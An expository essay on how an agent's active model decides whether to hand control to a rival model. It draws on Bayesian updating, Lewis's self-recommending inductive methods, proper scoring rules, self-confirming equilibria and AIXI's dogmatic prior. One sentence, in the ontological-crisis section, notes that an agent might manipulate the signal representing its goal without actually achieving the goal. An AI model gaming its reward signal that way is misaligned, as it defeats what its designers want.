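# When an agent's active model judges whether it should be replaced

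## The problem: a judge with a stake in the verdict

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. People, rats, robots and trading programs are all agents. Many agents have more than one way of choosing. A driver can follow habit or think about the route, and a robot can run on a fast controller while keeping a slower, more capable one in reserve. Usually only one of these methods directs the agent at a time. That method is the active model, and the alternatives are rival models. In a handover, control passes from the active model to a rival, either temporarily or permanently.

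An agent's active model often helps determine when it hands over control. The decision may use the model's own estimates, or the actions it selects may determine what evidence is available. An old legal rule forbids people to judge their own cases, but the same arrangement is common inside agents. It has a practical justification, since the active model is already running and a separate assessment would take extra time.

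An agent doesn't obviously need an active model, since it could keep every model, weight each by its probability and act on the weighted combination. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that instead uses a single model to interpret events and choose actions, and drops it only when a competitor fits the data sufficiently better. The case for this set-up is mostly that people behave this way. Economists switch from one theory to another, and the history of science includes paradigm shifts. For machines, the reason is more often to save computation, since running every controller at every step would defeat the purpose of having a fast one.

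### Models, policies and beliefs

A world model is an internal representation of an environment and how it changes, which an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small model of reality in their heads to try out alternatives before acting. A policy is a rule that maps the agent's observations to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The two overlap in practice. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that people use the term "world model" for everything from learned simulators to video generators, and that even a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. The distinction matters less for the handover problem, because the agent may be controlled by a world model with a planner attached, a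 policy alone or a whole program.

Beliefs need a little more vocabulary. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before some piece of evidence arrives. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, and Bayes's theorem gives it:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, gives the example of a disease that 2.5% of people have and a blood test that is wrong for 5% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. For someone who tests positive, the prior is 0.025, the likelihood is 0.95 and the posterior is only about 0.33, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber true positives among the few sick ones. With a prior of 0.5, the same result would give a posterior of 0.95. Two models with different priors can therefore assign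 very different probabilities to the same hypothesis given the same evidence.

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. In standard decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value therefore depends partly on the model that supplies the probabilities.

An agent can work out an action's value by planning, which is called model-based control, or use a value stored from past reward, which is called model-free control. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give the example of someone who has just moved house and is driving home from work. Model-based control works out the consequences of each turn on a mental map, so the new address changes the route at once. Model-free control relies on a stored value for each action in each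 situation. The left turn towards the old house has a high stored value because it has been rewarded hundreds of times, and a driver who is listening to the radio may well take it. Drummond and Niv explain that merely knowing about the move doesn't correct this value, because it is a single total of expected future reward, with no record of which part came from which later step. It can't change until the driver has taken the turn and been disappointed. Planning avoids this problem but is slow and laborious, so Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, treat the choice between the two as a trade-off between the extra reward from planning and the time and effort it takes.

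### Four parts of a handover decision

In *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a robot starts each task under the control of a fast network that generates short bursts of movement. A small add-on uses the network's internal activity to estimate the probability that the network will complete the task. When the estimate falls below a threshold, control passes to a slower agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI. Control returns to the fast network when the estimate recovers.

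Any handover decision depends on who makes the estimate, the evidence behind it, the standard applied, and the rule for switching. Any one of these can fail even when the other three are sound.

The judge is the part of the agent that makes the estimate. In the robot, this is the add-on, which has about 13 million parameters of its own but uses the fast network's representation of the scene and the movement that network has just planned.

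The robot bases its estimate on practice runs of the fast network, each marked only as a success or a failure, and on what the cameras currently show. Ba's agent has no practice runs and learns from outcomes as they occur. While one model stays in control, its choices produce all the new data.

The standards for replacement differ. The robot's judge estimates how likely the fast network is to succeed but makes no estimate for the slow agent, so the threshold has to serve as a proxy for the slow agent's quality. Ba's standard compares the two models using the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observed data are under one model than under the other. Neither standard directly compares the payoffs the two candidates would earn. A model can fit the data better and still lead to worse actions. Ba contrasts the Bayes factor with work by Fudenberg and Lanzani, in which models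 spread according to how well the resulting actions perform.

The switching rule determines whether a given estimate leads to a handover. An estimated 60% chance of success triggers a handover if the threshold is 70% but not if it is 50%, so two robots with the same judge can behave differently. Li and colleagues also allow a higher threshold for returning control than for giving it up, which keeps the robot from switching back and forth when the estimate stays near the threshold. In Ba's set-up, the agent switches when the Bayes factor in favour of the competing model exceeds a fixed number greater than 1.

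### Where the judge sits

The robot's judge is part of the active model, or as close to it as an add-on can be. Li and colleagues chose this design for speed, and also because a separate model that monitors the scene from outside has no access to what the network is about to do.

A rival can also select itself. Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains multiple sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given piece of text. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, removed the component that normally picks the experts. Instead, every expert starts processing the input, and only those with the strongest internal responses finish. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) drops the ranking too, so each expert's own score determines whether it activates. The robot also works this way part of the time. While the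 slow agent has control, the fast network keeps proposing movements and the add-on keeps rating them, so the inactive controller determines when it regains control.

A third party is the obvious remedy for self-judgment, but it has problems of its own. Lv and colleagues removed one such third party, called a router or gate, and their criticism of it applies widely. A router has no direct access to what the experts can do, so it has to predict which one to choose, without correct answers to learn from. Worse, an expert that receives unsuitable inputs may adapt to them and lose some of its earlier ability. Other third parties rely on the contenders' self-assessments. In the theory of habit and planning that Drummond and Niv present, each system supplies a value for an action and its own confidence in that value, and a separate arbiter follows the more confident system.

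Some systems mix the arrangements. In *AutoPILOT* (2026), an AI model writes a small program to play a video game, then waits while the program runs. The program can request a handover, for instance when it meets something it was not written for. The surrounding software can also return control without a request, for instance when the game stops at a shop and waits for a choice. *Tycho* (2026) compares different judges. Its game-playing agent keeps a world model in the form of a program. In some versions the acting agent decides when the program needs repair, and in another an automatic check determines this.

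That automatic check is probably harder to fool than an agent's opinion of its own work. But it isn't fully neutral, because it detects only the faults someone specified: an unusable program, too few predictions, or a mismatch between predicted and actual events. A third party is another model with its own assumptions, which would need another judge to check them, and so on.

### A stake without a motive

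The active model is self-referential in the relevant sense if its contents, or the actions it selects, affect the verdict on whether it stays. This can be true of a lookup table, so having a "stake" in the verdict doesn't imply that the model wants to stay in control.

The commuter's habit is close to being a judge with a stake in the verdict. On Drummond and Niv's account, confidence in a stored value rises with repetition. Years of driving to the old house leave behind a high value for the old turn and high confidence in that value, and both are out of date on the day of the move. If control goes to the more confident system, the habit may keep it, although no part of the driver was trying to bring that about. The same error makes the active model wrong about both the road and its own reliability.

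Courts take a similar view of human judges. In 1852 the House of Lords held that a Lord Chancellor should not have sat in a case involving a canal company in which he owned shares, though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. Kuhn (1962) found the same circularity in disputes between schools of scientists during scientific revolutions: "Each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence." He added that this does not make the arguments wrong.

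Self-assessment can work well. Li and colleagues tested their robot controller on a set of manipulation tasks with a 30% budget for calls to the slow agent. Calls timed by the self-estimate cut the fast network's failures by 57.6%, compared with 16.3% for randomly timed calls. The estimate is accurate because it was checked against something outside itself: it learned from actual successes and failures. Li and colleagues also split the practice scenes into two halves and used a predictor fitted to one half to produce training targets for the other, so that the estimate would not simply learn to match its own earlier guesses. It may not be as accurate in situations very unlike the practice runs.

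### Entrenchment and lock-in

A worse model can stay in control for two reasons, entrenchment and lock-in. Entrenchment is the amount of contrary evidence that a handover requires. It may grow the longer a model is in control, as it does when confidence in a habit rises with use. Lock-in is a state in which a better rival exists but nothing the agent will do or notice can cause a handover.

Suppose each informative observation is twice as probable under the rival model as under the active one. The Bayes factor for the rival then doubles with each observation, passing a switching threshold of 10 after four observations and a threshold of 1,000 after ten, so the agent replaces even a heavily entrenched model fairly soon. But if no informative observation ever arrives, the Bayes factor stays at 1, and the agent never switches at any threshold above 1.

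Both cases occur in the literature on Ba's agent. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) uses the same switching rule, and in its setting the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows in proportion to time whenever an incorrect model is compared with a correct one. It therefore eventually crosses any finite threshold, and a higher threshold only delays the switch. In Ba's own application to investors, extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like, but extreme pessimists stay out of it and can remain pessimists indefinitely.

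Some entrenchment is sensible because an agent that switched models at the slightest advantage would abandon good ones after a short run of bad luck, but lock-in is harder to justify.

### A running example

In its simplest form, the pessimistic investor is an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p, so it is the better choice when p is greater than 0.5.

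The agent has two models of the risky action. Under model A, which is in control, p = 0.3, while under the rival, model B, which is correct, p = 0.7.

| | Expected value under A | Expected value under B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risky action | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Recommended action | Safe | Risky |

A would favour the safe action for a single choice even if it were uncertain about p. If it spread its probability over many values of p with an average of 0.3, the expected value of one risky choice would still be 0.3. A also contains no reasoning error, since playing safe is correct if p = 0.3. An agent that acts on A therefore plays safe every time and receives a payoff of 0.5, which both models predicted.

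## How a method rates its rivals

The agent in this example might try to choose between its two models by asking which is more accurate. It can't check this directly because it doesn't know the true value of p. It has to estimate each model's accuracy, and any estimate must itself come from a model.

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis examined this problem for inductive methods, which are systematic ways of letting evidence fix degrees of belief. A method C assigns a probability C(h | e) to each hypothesis h, given evidence e. It also yields an estimate of any quantity m, such as the speed of a racehorse. The estimate is the average of the possible values v, weighted by the probability that C gives each one:

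E_C(m | e) = Σ v × C(m = v | e)

A method's accuracy depends on what the world is like, so it is a quantity too, and C can be used to estimate it for any method, including C itself. In Lewis's terms, C recommends a method if, by C's estimate, no rival is more accurate. A method that recommends itself is immodest, or self-recommending. Whether a method is immodest depends on the list of rivals, the measure of accuracy and the evidence so far.

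Lewis compared the agent to a shopper reading consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. The shopper must already know which magazine's ranking to trust before using the rankings to choose a magazine.

Self-recommendation is easy to achieve. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who investigates whether crystal gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, and sees the answer "Yes". But failing to recommend itself is a serious fault in a method. An agent that trusts such a method and wants accuracy should switch to the rival that the method rates more highly. If that rival recommends yet another method, the agent should switch again, and it can stop only at a method that recommends itself. Lewis concluded that self-recommendation is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient, because several methods may have it and the agent must then choose among them on other grounds.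 So if an accuracy-seeking agent settles on a model by following its own estimates, that model will recommend itself, but it may still be inaccurate.

### Lewis's theorem

Lewis hoped that few methods would pass the test, which would make it useful for choosing among them. He tried it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described in 1952. Suppose an agent draws balls from a large population containing k colours. After s draws, of which s_i had colour i, a Carnap method gives this probability that the next ball has colour i:

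(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ measures caution. The agent in effect adds λ imaginary balls to its sample, divided equally among the colours, so a high λ keeps the estimate near 1/k until the real sample is large. With two colours, the probability that the next ball is red comes out as follows:

| λ | After one ball, red | After ten balls, all red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
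| 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For accuracy, Lewis used a measure of Carnap's. It takes the estimates that a method would make of each colour's share of the population, over all samples of some small size, and averages their squared errors. The best λ then depends only on how unevenly the colours divide the population. If R is the sum of the squared shares, it is

λ = (1 − R) / (R − 1/k)

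For a population that is 70% red and 30% white, R is 0.58 and the best λ is 5.25. For a 90–10 split the best λ is about 0.56, and for a population of one colour it is 0. Caution helps less when the population is lopsided, because small samples then reflect its proportions more accurately.

The agent doesn't know R, so the λ recommended under each method depends on that method's own estimate of R. For example, in a very large population with two colours, after ten red draws, the method with λ = 2 estimates R at about 0.86, which gives a recommended λ of 0.39. Using λ = 0.39 gives a recommended λ of 0.07, and using 0.07 gives 0.01. The recommended λ equals the one in use only at 0.

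Lewis proved that for any sample an agent has seen, exactly one of Carnap's methods recommends itself. If the sample is empty or contains only one colour, that method is λ = 0. An agent using λ = 0 must be certain, after seeing a single red ball, that the next one is red. Before seeing any balls, it must be certain that any two have the same colour.

Lewis thought it plainly unreasonable to believe either. But if only Carnap's methods are acceptable, and only methods that recommend themselves deserve trust, an agent with a one-colour sample has no acceptable method. He thought this was worse than ordinary scepticism about induction, which holds only that there are no good reasons for any method. He still required methods to recommend themselves and looked for the fault elsewhere, preferably in the measure of accuracy.

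In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, Spielman (1972) argued that Lewis made a conceptual error when he set up his equations. An estimate of accuracy should ignore situations that the evidence has ruled out, but Lewis's measure also counted a method's performance on samples that the agent knew it had not drawn. This matters in the case of the ten red balls because the method with λ = 2 has already used them to infer that the population is lopsided. An agent that lowers λ because of that inference, and then applies the new λ to the same ten balls, counts them twice.

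Spielman showed that, with the correction, every admissible Carnap method recommends itself, so he judged Lewis's test useless for choosing between them. Lewis had considered a related change in 1971, averaging only over samples that include the one observed, but λ = 0 still came out best when the sample was empty. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis called Spielman's broader change a remedy and credited him with the proof. He also repeated that nobody in their right mind would trust λ = 0.

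The dispute matters for handovers because, under the original measure, nearly every method's own ratings favor replacing it, while under the corrected measure no method's ratings do.

### How the measure of accuracy decides

A single forecast shows the effect of the measure more simply. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7, and the agent can announce any number between 0 and 1. The error is the gap between the announced number and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

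| Announcement | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

If a model gives rain probability p and a rival announces probability x, the model's expected squared error for the rival is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². This is lowest at x = p, so the model rates its own probability as the best announcement. The expected absolute error is p + x(1 − 2p), which is linear in x, so the best announcement is 0 or 1 unless p is exactly 0.5. When p is above 0.5, the model therefore rates a rival that is certain of rain above one that announces p.

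A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is strictly proper if, whenever expected scores are calculated using a coherent set of probabilities (one that obeys the laws of probability), that set has a better expected score than any other. Squared error, also called the Brier score, is strictly proper, but absolute error is not. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) notes that the same mathematics covers payments that encourage forecasters to report their real opinions and the loss functions used in machine learning.

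Another defect of absolute error is that it can favor incoherent credences over coherent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three propositions, exactly one of which is true. Someone who assigns each a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever is true, while someone who incoherently assigns 0 to all three has a total error of only 1.

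Philosophers may have chosen strictly proper rules because they give the desired answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes this complaint about a well-known derivation of the Brier score that more or less assumes absolute error is excluded. The philosopher James Joyce offered a more substantial argument for these rules. An agent could learn that any given coherent set of probabilities matches the objective chances, and it should then adopt exactly that set. A measure that rated some other set at least as highly would permit the agent to abandon the only rational response to its evidence. Alan Hájek objected that some probabilities may not be possible objective chances, such as those an agent assigns to claims about the chances themselves. His objection might extend to probabilities about mathematics or ethics.

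A practical argument is probably more persuasive for an agent that acts on its forecasts. Suppose the agent can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The price is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent buys whenever the price is below its announced probability. If the chance of rain is 0.7, announcing 0.7 earns 0.245 on average. Announcing 1 earns 0.20, because the agent then also buys tickets that cost more than they are worth. Announcing x loses (x − 0.7)²/2 on average compared with announcing 0.7, which is half the extra squared error.

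In the running example, model A's forecast for the risky action is 0.3 and B's is 0.7. By A's estimate, the expected squared error is 0.21 for its own forecast and 0.37 for B's. By B's estimate, these numbers are reversed. Each model rates its own forecast better by the same margin, so the agent can't use these ratings to determine which model is right. Under a strictly proper rule, no fixed rival forecast has a better expected score than a coherent model's own forecast, by that model's estimate. With absolute error, an agent using A would switch to a third model on which the risky action never pays, even though that model is further from the truth than A.

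A self-estimate is still useful as a prediction that later scores can contradict. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an exploratory essay on forecasting, proposes comparing the score a forecaster should expect if the forecasts are the true probabilities with the score it actually gets. If B is correct and the agent tries the risky action many times, A's average squared error will be close to 0.37 instead of the expected 0.21. The comparison can't show that a forecast of 0.5 is wrong, because its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. An agent that always chooses the safe action gets no scores for the risky action, so it can't make the comparison there.

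### When a model can favour a rival

A coherent model can still rate a rival above itself if the rival's forecast isn't fixed in advance. Suppose the agent gives rain a probability of 0.7 and is about to hear from a forecaster who has seen the radar. It thinks there is a 60% chance she will announce 0.9 and a 40% chance she will announce 0.4, and it regards both numbers as reliable. Her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15, which is better than the agent's own 0.21. The agent expects any other fixed number to do worse than 0.7, but it expects the forecaster to do better because her number will depend on what she saw on the radar.

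*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory of deference on this distinction. In this theory, an agent defers to an expert if, for any decision, it would rather use the expert's opinions than its own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate on every reasonable measure.

A simpler principle, Reflection, requires the agent to adopt whatever probabilities the expert turns out to have. It fails when the expert is unsure whether its own opinions are the expert ones. Philosophers call such an expert modest, in a sense unrelated to Lewis's. A popular repair requires the agent to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues showed that this repair is too weak. In their example there are two possibilities, and the supposed expert always gives a probability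 of 0.8 to the false one. An agent split evenly between the two can satisfy the repaired principle, even though it knows the expert would lose every bet. Their own condition excludes this case because the agent would rather decide for itself.

They also distinguish deferring on every question from deferring on only some. People sensibly rely on a weather forecaster to predict tomorrow's rain but not to decide whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Deferring on only some questions lets an agent with several models hand over to a rival just the tasks on which the rival is better informed.

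The active model can use ordinary new evidence without giving up control. Once the agent hears the forecaster say 0.9, its own probability becomes 0.9, and it again expects no fixed rival to do better. A handover makes more sense if the rival will keep receiving evidence that the active model can't get in time or at all.

An agent may also have reason to defer because its computation is limited. The results about strictly proper rules assume that a model has already worked out everything that follows from its evidence, which no real agent has done. A person who guesses that 37 × 43 is about 1,600 can expect a calculator to do better, even though the calculator has no extra evidence about the world. Similarly, the fast robot controller described earlier can expect its slower partner to do better, because the partner can spend longer on the same scene.

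In all these cases the active model still judges who is better informed. If it mistakes a bad forecaster for a good one, it will recommend a harmful handover as readily as a useful one.

### Is self-assessment circular?

When a method helps judge its own reliability, the verdict may look worthless. David Hume famously made a version of this objection to induction, which means inferring what will happen from what has happened. Induction has worked well so far, but concluding from this that it will keep working uses induction again.

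In *Tracking Track Records*, Lipton (2000) replied that people assess inductive methods inductively all the time, and often with good reason. They test thermometers and check whether a witness has been truthful before. The Apollo spacecraft carried three identical computers that performed the same calculations. If one computer's result differed from the other two, the system used the majority result, so the computers in effect checked one another.

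Lipton separates such checks from what he calls self-certification. Suppose someone argues that an instrument is reliable because its past readings were accurate, but their only reason for believing the readings were accurate is that the instrument gave them. That argument is worthless even if the instrument is excellent. Lipton's test is whether the evidence tracks the conclusion, meaning that the person would have noticed if the method had been unreliable. Neither the instrument's owner nor Lewis's fortune-teller would have noticed. By contrast, the robot estimated its own success from practice runs that had actually succeeded or failed, so a poor controller would have produced a poor record.

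On this view, a good record of independently checked predictions can support induction, even though the step from past to future uses induction. The premise that induction has worked differs from the conclusion that it will work, and the premise could have turned out false. One difficulty is that if induction were unreliable, we could not infer anything about the future from past failures either. Lipton answers that the test doesn't have to work equally well in both directions. It is enough that a bad record would have made us stop trusting induction, even if we could not then infer that it would keep failing.

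A harder case comes from Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, which starts with two people who draw three red balls and six white ones from an urn. One first thought every proportion of red was equally likely, and now gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. The other first thought the urn held ten balls of each colour, and now gives a 7/11 chance. The same evidence has moved them in opposite directions, and each expects their own forecast to have the lower squared error.

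Yudkowsky then imagines minds that apply the second pattern to everything, so that the more often something happens, the less they expect it to happen again. When asked why they keep a way of thinking that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. They fail Lipton's test because their confidence doesn't track their reliability. But the test gives them no reason to change, because they take a long run of failures as a sign that their method will work next time. Lipton accepts that his argument similarly has no force against a sceptic who refuses to make inductions.

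Yudkowsky responds that there is no neutral place from which to judge. A person who decides to trust a computer program over their own brain still uses their brain to decide. He recommends examining every principle, including induction, with all of one's present abilities, and changing any that fail by their own standards. He points out that people who lose their religion do so while still religious, for example when they notice that their prayers go unanswered. He also thinks humans have some reason to trust their starting point, since natural selection would have eliminated minds that learned the opposite of what experience showed.

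In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky says the practical case he had in mind was an AI deciding whether to rewrite the part of itself that performs induction, which is related to the question of what a program can prove about its successor. He doesn't treat self-consistency as a sign of truth, since an imaginary map of a city and four copies of it will agree with one another just as five accurate maps will. He concedes that he has no formal account of what separates acceptable self-examination from circular logic. Lipton's tracking test seems the best available candidate, though it works only if the agent can check the method's outputs against something else.

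### Rivals that use different concepts

The rivals discussed so far assign different probabilities to the same propositions. A new model may also describe the world in new terms, and then a coherent model is no longer guaranteed to prefer its own forecasts. Pérez Carballo illustrates this in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* with the Brier score, summed over every possibility a model distinguishes. A model that assigns 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to no rain has an expected total error of 0.42 by its own probabilities. A rival without the concept of rain distinguishes only one possibility, that something will happen, and assigns it probability 1, so its error is 0. By this measure, the agent should replace the better-informed model with the less informed one.

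Other measures avoid that particular result. The spherical score, another strictly proper rule, never favours a rival that merely draws fewer distinctions, and the logarithmic score never favours one that merely draws more. But Pérez Carballo proved that if rivals can use any propositions, then under every continuous measure some coherent model gives at least one rival an expected score at least as good as its own.

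*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes a separate problem that arises when an agent's goal refers to the contents of its current model, or ontology. For instance, programmers might give an agent that has learned classical physics the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states satisfy the goal. An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers usually want changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate the signal that represents those changes instead of making them.

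His solution is a translation from the new model to the old. For each state s of the new model, the map φ gives a probability φ(o | s) that it corresponds to state o of the old one. The new state's utility, meaning how desirable it is, is then the average of the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. It then compares this result with the direct prediction. It also compares what the two models predict the agent will see. The search weights both models equally, so the outgoing model has no extra influence on the translation.

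De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. After ten runs of the search, the best map matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same map would have given the fourth of the five new positions a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, leaving the agent with a partial preference that nobody specified.

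De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a limited number of states and unchanged sensors and actions, and the search becomes impractical when the models are large.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts are certain to survive such a change. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

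- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, the two parts give no further information about each other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine the latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any moderately large chunk reveals the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk.

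Wentworth and Lorell proved that if the first agent's latent is natural, it can be worked out from the second agent's latent, provided the second latent also satisfies mediation. Anything both parts reveal must be something they share, and a latent that accounts for everything they share has to contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones carry this guarantee, because the second agent could use either part as its latent and the first agent's latent must be recoverable even then.

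If the conditions hold approximately, so do the results. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, with an average remaining uncertainty of about 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit). The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

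This helps de Blanc's physicist agent somewhat. A goal about the movement of atoms may not carry over to quantum mechanics, but a goal about temperature should, as long as both models predict the same behaviour for separate chunks of gas and the new one explains whatever the chunks have in common. Not every concept is protected in this way, because many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that the two models already make the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world. An agent can therefore use it to learn which of its goals will carry over to a rival, but not which model to believe when their predictions differ, as those of A and B do.

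## How the active model shapes the evidence about itself

The agent in the running example always plays safe, and A and B both assign probability 1 to the resulting payoff of 0.5. The Bayes factor in favour of B after n rounds is therefore 1ⁿ / 1ⁿ = 1 for any n.

Risky choices would provide evidence about which model is correct. Each success is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as probable under B as under A, and each failure is about 2.3 times as probable under A as under B. If B is correct, a typical run of ten risky choices has seven successes and three failures, which gives a Bayes factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, in favor of B. That would satisfy many switching rules, but an agent that acts on A never makes a risky choice, so it never collects this evidence.

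Keeping both models and averaging them doesn't necessarily help. If the agent gives B a probability of 0.4, the expected reward of the risky action is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, which is still below 0.5. An agent that considers only its next reward will keep choosing the safe action and learn nothing, so a million rounds later it will still give B a probability of 0.4. An agent that planned further ahead might try the risky action to learn from the result.

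An agent can become locked into its active model when the actions it selects using that model prevent evidence against the model from arising. Lock-in can also occur through attention, when the evidence arrives but the agent ignores it because it seems irrelevant under the active model.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call the agent's situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined it as a pattern of play in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes may be wrong, and players never see anything that contradicts them, however often they repeat the game. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, is stricter, because players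 must also be right about what would happen if they alone changed course. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, notes that Battigalli had independently introduced the idea in 1987 as conjectural equilibrium.

The running example is a game for one player against chance. Playing safe while believing A is a self-confirming equilibrium, since the safe action is best if p = 0.3 and the agent is right about that action's reward. Playing risky while believing B is another. The agent gets 0.5 a round in the first equilibrium and an average of 0.7 in the second, but it observes nothing in the first that gives it information about the second.

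Better feedback can remove the worse equilibrium. If the agent saw after each round what the risky action would have yielded, it would soon have strong evidence against A. Formenti proves a similar general result, that more informative feedback shrinks the set of self-confirming outcomes, even among players who suspect that all their models are wrong.

The trap works in only one direction. If B were in control and A were correct, the agent would take the risky action, succeed 30% of the time and quickly gather evidence against B. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* draws the same contrast for economic policy. A government that adopts a new policy because of a false belief sees results that count against that belief, but one that keeps its old policy because of a false belief may never discover the error. A model that underrates the alternatives is therefore more likely to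 be locked in than one that overrates them, which fits what happened to Ba's pessimistic and optimistic investors.

Patience corrects only some false beliefs. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), a later paper by the same two economists, examines which false beliefs survive among patient people who experiment sensibly while young. The belief that lightning strikes criminals would not survive, because young people would commit a few crimes and discover that it was false.

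The Code of Hammurabi relied on a more durable belief. Under one of its laws, an accused man had to jump into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house, but if he survived, the accuser was put to death. Anyone who believes the river spares the innocent will avoid making a false accusation, and only a false accusation could reveal that the river drowns innocent and guilty alike. Accusers act only after a crime, and crimes are rare when the system works, so a young accuser would risk death for knowledge that might be of no use for years. For the same reason, an agent may never test a rival model that would take control only in rare situations.

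### An agent that considers every possibility

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that lock-in can happen even to an agent that rules out almost nothing. The agent is AIXI, a theoretical design that Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a positive prior probability. It then updates by Bayes's theorem and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, taking into account everything it might learn along the way. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation, but theorists use it as an ideal.

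AIXI's prior isn't unique. It depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language that describes the environments. Leike and Hutter used this freedom to construct what they call the dogmatic prior. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the construction has three steps:

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as always playing safe, and any ordinary prior for AIXI. Averaging all the environments by their prior weights gives a mixture, ξ.
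2. Define an environment ν that produces the same observations and rewards as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, the reward is 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
3. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

The new mixture includes ξ, so it still gives every computable environment some weight and is a legitimate prior for AIXI. Its weights on ν and ξ add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. As shares of the total, they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

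While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes. The Bayes factor between them therefore stays at 1, as it did for A and B, and their shares don't change. However long the agent follows π, its estimate of the chance that departing from π leads to hell stays the same.

With ε = 0.1, the agent's options look like this, where V is the average future reward it expects from continuing with π:

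| | Share of weight | Value of following π | Value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hell environment ν | 0.909 | V | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture ξ | 0.091 | V | At most 1 |
| Both together | 1 | V | At most 0.091 |

Departing is worth at most 0.091 even if the ordinary mixture predicts a perfect reward afterwards. That limit already includes the benefit of anything the agent might learn by departing, so planning ahead doesn't lead the agent to depart.

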